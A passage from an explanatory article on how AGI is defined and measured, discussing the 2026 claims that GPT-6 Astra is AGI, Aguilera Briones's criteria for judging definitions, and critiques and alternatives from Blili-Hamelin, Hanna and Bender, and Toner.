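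Smaller amounts of practice also distort scores. People who took an advanced version of Raven's matrices three times solved about two more of its 36 puzzles on each repeat. Researchers later attributed such gains to familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategies, not to better reasoning. Gignac and Szodorai therefore object to the common practice of training AI systems on the same type of puzzle as the test uses. They think that even when models' scores on many tests rise and fall together, "artificial general achievement" may be a better name for the result.

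This distinction raises a problem for Chen and his colleagues' second tier. People study for tests like Olympiads and PhD-level questions, so success on them is achievement. In a person, high achievement in ten unrelated fields is also strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody has time to practise all ten for thousands of hours. A model can have trained on all ten, so the same results are weaker evidence of how well it will do in an eleventh.

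In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai judged that the evidence showed achievement rather than intelligence in AI systems. Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the evidence of intelligence they ask for, though it is unknown how far its training had prepared it for those games.

Whether skills gained through practice are enough for AGI depends on the definition. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work would meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter even if all its skills came from practice. It would meet Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence only if it also succeeded at tasks it had not practiced.

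### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing on Astra's release by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, on 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

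Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre. These ties are a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on his judgment, though they don't make him wrong.

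It was also his second such announcement of the year. In March he had said AGI was already here, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra six months later.

Reports differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web writes that he used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which it describes as systems generally smarter than humans. That wording comes from a different OpenAI statement, and the Charter's definition concerns economically valuable work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) finds that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

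Brockman's own account supports the Society. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls AGI a "blurry thing" that people define in their own ways. He says OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI's arrival, but it has not happened that way. He comes closest to a criterion when he says that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores its memories in its parameters or in written notes.

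Whether a model may use saved notes can reverse a verdict on its general capability. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding tool, that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search its earlier work. This counts towards AGI by Brockman's criterion, but graders using the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would take the notes away before testing long-term memory. Brockman identifies learning as a property to measure but doesn't specify the tasks, the human baseline or how much learning would be enough.

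Critics objected at once. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that testers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Finding one would refute a claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not the claim that it matches people at most cognitive tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses critics of moving the goalposts, arguing that several of the Marcus–Brundage tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of using those tasks as a minimum for AGI, but it does not supply the definition that Huang left out.

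Researchers who broadly agree about what models can do still reach different verdicts on AGI because some judge by breadth and others by efficiency or originality. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because learning to predict text gave them an open-ended range of abilities. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and that it lacks a creative spark.

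### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

Because Brockman and Huang had not named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its list runs from Turing's imitation game to METR's time horizons, and includes tests of robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery. The Society concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

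The Society's table has no Astra results for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's game and the original Lovelace test, and instead cites evidence from earlier GPT models. That evidence is a weak substitute. GPT-4.5 passed the three-party Turing test with one prompt and failed it with another, so its results do not show how a different model would do. OpenAI trained Astra for professional work and clear communication, which might make it better or worse at passing for a person.

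The launch figures also include no test of controlling a robot or driving a car, so they provide no evidence about the coffee test. They have no comparison with professionals on GDPval and no score on the ten-domain definition. These missing results don't count against Astra, but calling it AGI under one of these proposals requires the result that proposal specifies.

The Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof but did not find it, so crediting Astra with the whole achievement would overstate what it can do alone. The proof is relevant evidence of what OpenAI's technology as a whole can do, but only the formalisation and verification count when assessing whether Astra is AGI.

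Later results have strengthened both sides' arguments. Brockman and Huang could cite the week-long tasks in METR's November update and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. Their critics could cite the models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own research. Neither Brockman nor Huang had said in September which results would count.

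## Choosing a definition of AGI, or doing without one

GPT-6 Astra meets some definitions of AGI and fails others, so if Brockman and Huang had named a definition in September 2026, they and their critics could each have picked one that supported their view. No one could have determined from Astra's results which definition to use. Some researchers have therefore begun to assess the definitions themselves, while others would rather drop the term.

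### Five criteria for a definition

In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones, of the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, published *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a procedure for public bodies that must decide whether to adopt somebody else's definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones thinks that intelligence shares several features of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts" in 1956. These are terms from politics, art and morality that people dispute endlessly because using them involves both description and value judgment. Aguilera Briones therefore asks which definition would let independent evaluators reach the same verdict about a system, rather than which one is true.

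Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, and adds a sixth position that refuses to set a threshold. One example of each receives a score of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Test: does the definition supply a procedure that a system could fail and that other people could repeat?
- Generality: does it require breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or on tasks for which nobody prepared the system?
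- Autonomy: does it state whether the system must act on its own? A clear "no" scores as high as a clear "yes".
- Standard: does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Stability: will the rule mean the same thing in later years, with a record of any changes?

| What counts as an achievement | Example | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
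| Performance on tasks | A composite of popular definitions | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's 2023 levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| A full cognitive profile | The ten-domain definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | Chollet's definition, with ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
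| No threshold | *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 critique | Low | – | – | – | – |

No definition scores high on everything. Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the scores, because a total would hide where each definition is weak.

The ratings in the two best rows look too generous. By the paper's own rule, a definition gets only "partial" for its test if it leaves open something that could change the verdict. *A Definition of AGI* lets graders choose the tests and judge, for example, whether a conversation flowed naturally. Since a system must score 100%, two graders who disagree about one conversation could reach opposite verdicts. Chollet's high score reflects the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which anyone can repeat. But ARC Prize itself says that saturating them would not prove AGI, so nobody has a complete test for the ability to acquire "any skill a human can".

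Aguilera Briones chose the examples, wrote the criteria and assigned every score. A second scorer might produce a different table, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that no one has yet checked whether independent scorers would agree.

### Who certifies AGI and who may change the rule

A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may revise the definition. The audit has no score. An author with a stake in the verdict may still have written a good definition, just as a company may write a technically sound safety standard for itself, but the public has reason to want an independent check.

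The two definitions that tied in the table differ in the audit. The ten-domain definition takes its structure from the work of psychologists who had no stake in AI, but its authors chose how to adapt and weight the tests, did the grading themselves and offer no way to appeal. ARC Prize certifies results through a public competition and explains each new version of its benchmark, but keeps control of the tasks.

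Aguilera Briones thinks the audit matters most to governments that rely on definitions written elsewhere. The nineteen countries in a Latin American index of AI produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. They are unlikely to write the leading benchmarks, but they could afford analysts to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse a revision, since this costs far less than building data centres. Aguilera Briones calls this capacity "definitional sovereignty".

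One objection is that shared definitions help everyone, because countries can compare results and small states don't have to write their own. Aguilera Briones accepts shared definitions as long as each country can still contest them. The paper also applies the audit to its author, who discloses that they would benefit professionally if governments adopted these ideas.

### OpenAI's Charter under the criteria

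The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition, for example, scores "partial" on every criterion because it addresses the right issue each time but leaves a decision open.

Four of the Charter's scores reflect gaps described earlier: it sets no procedure for comparing a system with workers, no rule for counting work, no limit on human help and no standard of worker to beat. It scores only partially on stability because it does not explain what happens to the definition when occupations disappear and new ones replace them.

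OpenAI wrote the definition of AGI in its Charter and can revise it without outside approval. The company could gain from announcing AGI, which may attract investors, or from denying it, which may limit its legal and contractual obligations. The Charter names nobody to certify that a system meets the definition and provides no way to appeal a decision. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft left the decision to OpenAI alone until the companies added an expert panel in 2025.

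A few changes would raise the scores of the Charter's definition. It could define AGI as a single system that, given only written instructions, does better work than the median practitioner in most of the occupations on a published 2025 list. Graders from each occupation would compare the system's work with the practitioner's on a random sample of tasks, without knowing which was which, and later changes to the list would not affect earlier verdicts. This version would probably score high on all five criteria. An independent body could apply it, though people could still reasonably object to counting occupations instead of hours, or to using the median practitioner as the standard.

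A definition can score highly without being sensible, however. Suppose someone defined AGI as a system that, without human help, beats the median candidate in the 2025 school-leaving exams in fifty named subjects. This definition is clear about domains, comparison group and autonomy, and the exam papers never change. But a system could pass without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. The criteria measure whether evaluators can apply a definition consistently, not whether it has construct validity. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition may serve public decisions badly and still describe intelligence well.

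### One claim and several verdicts

Aguilera Briones tests the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is reconstructed from public debate rather than taken from any one person. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the systems could qualify as AGI only under the first family, and only if evaluators accepted the claimant's choice of tasks. They ranked as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels and did not qualify under the ten-domain definition or Chollet's. The Charter's definition could not settle the claim without evidence that AI had replaced labour, and under the sixth position no verdict should be given.

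The claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions the well-educated adult. The ten-domain definition uses the same standard but requires a system to match that adult in every domain, whereas the claim requires success only on tasks the claimant selected. A system with no long-term memory could therefore satisfy the claim and fail the definition.

A supporter of the claim could reply that the strict definitions demand too much, because a system that can already do most of an educated adult's job shouldn't also have to match that adult's memory. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument about which definition to use for a decision, and wants people to make it openly before they announce a verdict.

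The rejection under Chollet's definition relied on low scores in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Later systems have scored far higher, so those puzzles no longer give a reason to reject the claim, although Chollet's definition covers much more than puzzles. The rejection under the ten-domain definition still stands, but only for the systems its authors graded, the latest of which is GPT-5. New results can change the verdict under a given definition, but they can't determine which definition to use.

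### Six objections to AGI as a research goal

In a 2025 position paper for a leading machine learning conference, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the field should stop treating AGI as its single guiding goal, or "north star", even if the term were better defined. They describe six traps that researchers can fall into when they set goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use one word for different aims. Two laboratories may both say they are working towards AGI when one is trying to automate office work and the other to build a machine that learns like a child. Neither has to defend its choice, because they appear to agree. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think disagreement itself is harmful. They compare AGI with privacy and fairness, where open dispute has helped people see which values are in conflict.

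The second trap is bad science. A vague goal lets researchers interpret almost any result as progress. In one example, researchers treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it resembled human imagination. Vagueness also makes it harder to distinguish testing a hypothesis from demonstrating a useful tool. A team that tries twenty things and reports the one that worked has done exploratory research, but may write it up as if it had predicted the result.

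The third is to present a choice about values as a purely technical one. "Intelligence", like "health", implies a view of which abilities are desirable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise proposals for universal intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's, for leaving that view unexamined.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the fourth trap the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, and it revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Today researchers gain money and reputation from topping benchmarks, even when the scores are poor guides to performance in real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed partly to encourage new ideas, has become another benchmark that researchers chase for these rewards.

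"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers create by taking shortcuts. Describing a system as general lets developers put off deciding what it is for. It also makes the system harder to test, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for every environment has no standard conditions.

The last trap is exclusion. People who hope to build a system for everyone often leave most of its intended users out of the design. They may also claim that the system matches doctors or lawyers without consulting any, or ignore what psychologists have learned about intelligence. Because much work on AGI depends on enormous computing power, a few companies have far more influence over its goals than universities do.

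### Specific and plural goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific scientific, engineering and social goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and involve more disciplines and affected groups in choosing them. For example, a hospital might ask for a system that finds a particular cancer on scans earlier than radiologists do, with no more false alarms. Doctors could check whether it had succeeded, and patients could argue that another disease deserved the money more. Using different methods would also mean spreading computing power across several approaches, so that the field loses less if the most popular one fails.

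These are good reasons to prefer specific goals, but they don't show how much harm the term AGI does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give examples of each trap but don't compare research on AGI with similar research that avoids the term. All six traps exist without the term, and laboratories that replaced "AGI" with "advanced reasoning" might still fall into most of them. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks showed that researchers often rely on contested definitions of much narrower abilities too.

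If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest replacing AGI with "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal has a similar weakness. People disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, and nobody has a test for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such disagreements through democratic deliberation, which may be the right way to choose goals for society but does not make this goal specific.

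They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They concede that Google DeepMind's levels help to expose disagreements and that further improvements are possible. But they think people value AGI largely because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with pluralism. They add that the word has acquired a cultural meaning that a careful definition cannot remove. The announcements of September 2026 support this last point, because they attracted wide attention without defining AGI.

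### Does the term serve its promoters?

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI vary in ways that mainly suit the people trying to build it. They say the term carries a promise of endless abundance and helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money.

One of their examples is the January 2025 launch of Stargate, an AI infrastructure project, where Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said AGI was coming "very, very soon". They also cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who suggested that AGI would solve climate change and that people should therefore not worry about AI's emissions. They believe such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives had just passed. They would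 ask anyone who invokes AGI what social problem the speaker wants to cover up.

Predictions of disaster, like promises, can make AI seem immensely powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's boosters and those who warn of human extinction both help sustain this image.

As with Huang's announcement, a speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim but do not make it false. The charge of self-interest fits some definitions better than others. A profit criterion for AGI plainly suited the companies that agreed on it. By contrast, GPT-5 scored little more than half the available points under the ten-domain definition, and ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI.

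Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as programs proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That describes how developers train the underlying models better than what the models can do. By late 2026 language models could write working software and help prove new theorems, so claims about powerful AI are harder to dismiss as marketing. The questions about accountability remain, because whether a model counts as AGI does not affect whether its data centre deserves public money or who answers for the emissions.

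### Why keep a vague term?

Supporters of AGI as a concept reply that people need a shared target to see how far AI has come and to prepare for its risks. Burnell and colleagues argue that without a clear measure, people can't know how close AGI is. A government that tracked only specific goals, such as better cancer detection, might miss a system that was becoming good enough at everything to replace most office workers. Repeating a broad test over time would give some warning.

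This is a strong argument for a stable and broad measure, but such a measure does not need a threshold for AGI. Since 2025, METR has tracked the length of tasks that models can complete without specifying a length at which a model becomes an AGI, and its results can still help a government to plan.

Another reply is that a concept can have a vague boundary and still be meaningful. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but most people are clearly one or the other. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not an AGI under any serious definition, and a machine that could do everything any person can do would be one under nearly all of them. Bennett complains that hype has turned the term into a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever they like, but still regards AGI as a rigorous field of research.

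The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared pursuing AGI to driving to the Bay Area, in that people disagree more about the destination as they get closer. Two people who leave New York together can agree on "the Bay Area" for most of the drive, because they would take the same roads either way. Near the end, they may find that one meant San Francisco and the other San Jose, which are about an hour apart.

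Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar point in 2026, describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI systems could do only narrow tasks such as reading postcodes or filtering spam, they were so far from meeting any definition of AGI that the differences between definitions did not matter. Abilities have since improved unevenly, so the best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. If abilities had improved evenly, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

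Her account shows where the comparison with baldness fails. Baldness varies along one scale, so people who disagree about a borderline case at least agree on what to count. People who disagree about AGI may be counting different things, such as jobs, mental abilities or the number of examples a system needs to learn. Moving the threshold on one scale would not settle which scale to use. The vagueness reply answers the charge that AGI means nothing, but it does not make the term safe to use in a contract or a law.

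### Milestones in place of AGI

Toner recommends naming the particular change that one has in mind and explaining why it matters. She suggests four milestones:

- AI that does all AI research and development, which could make further progress much faster.
- AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that needs no human help to obtain energy or chips, and could therefore survive without people.
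- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

A system could reach one of these without the others, so people worried about jobs and people worried about consciousness no longer have to argue about the same word. Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also asks for clearer milestones. She disputed the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.

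According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a threshold anyone can act on, because AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread through society rather than on a sudden breakthrough. This argument is more convincing for jobs than for some dangers. Millions of employers have to change how they work before AI transforms employment, but a single group with one very capable system could carry out a serious cyberattack.

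Specific milestones still need operational definitions. "As adaptable as humans", like the Charter, does not specify which humans or which tasks, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Automated AI research is easier to check, because a laboratory can record which decisions its staff still make. Even so, a definition of "fully" automated research would need to state how much human involvement it allows, such as whether a laboratory qualifies if its staff only approve one budget a month.

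The audit questions also apply when developers set thresholds without using the term AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic already have thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, and these don't depend on anyone declaring AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that each company wrote its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic publishes a record of changes to its policy and says it aims to have outsiders review its decisions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions with advice from an internal safety group. Members of the public have no say at either company in certifying a model or revising the rules.

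Which definition or milestone to use depends on the decision. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for public verdicts and notes that other purposes call for different priorities. A loose definition may be enough to bring researchers to the same conference, while a forecaster needs a quantity with a measurable trend. A rule that triggers safety precautions should tolerate false alarms. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if a system has a dangerous ability. The precaution is worth taking, on average, whenever the probability of that ability exceeds 1%. A court deciding whether the same system had met the terms of a contract would normally require a probability above 50%, so evidence strong enough to justify a regulator's precaution could be too weak for the court.
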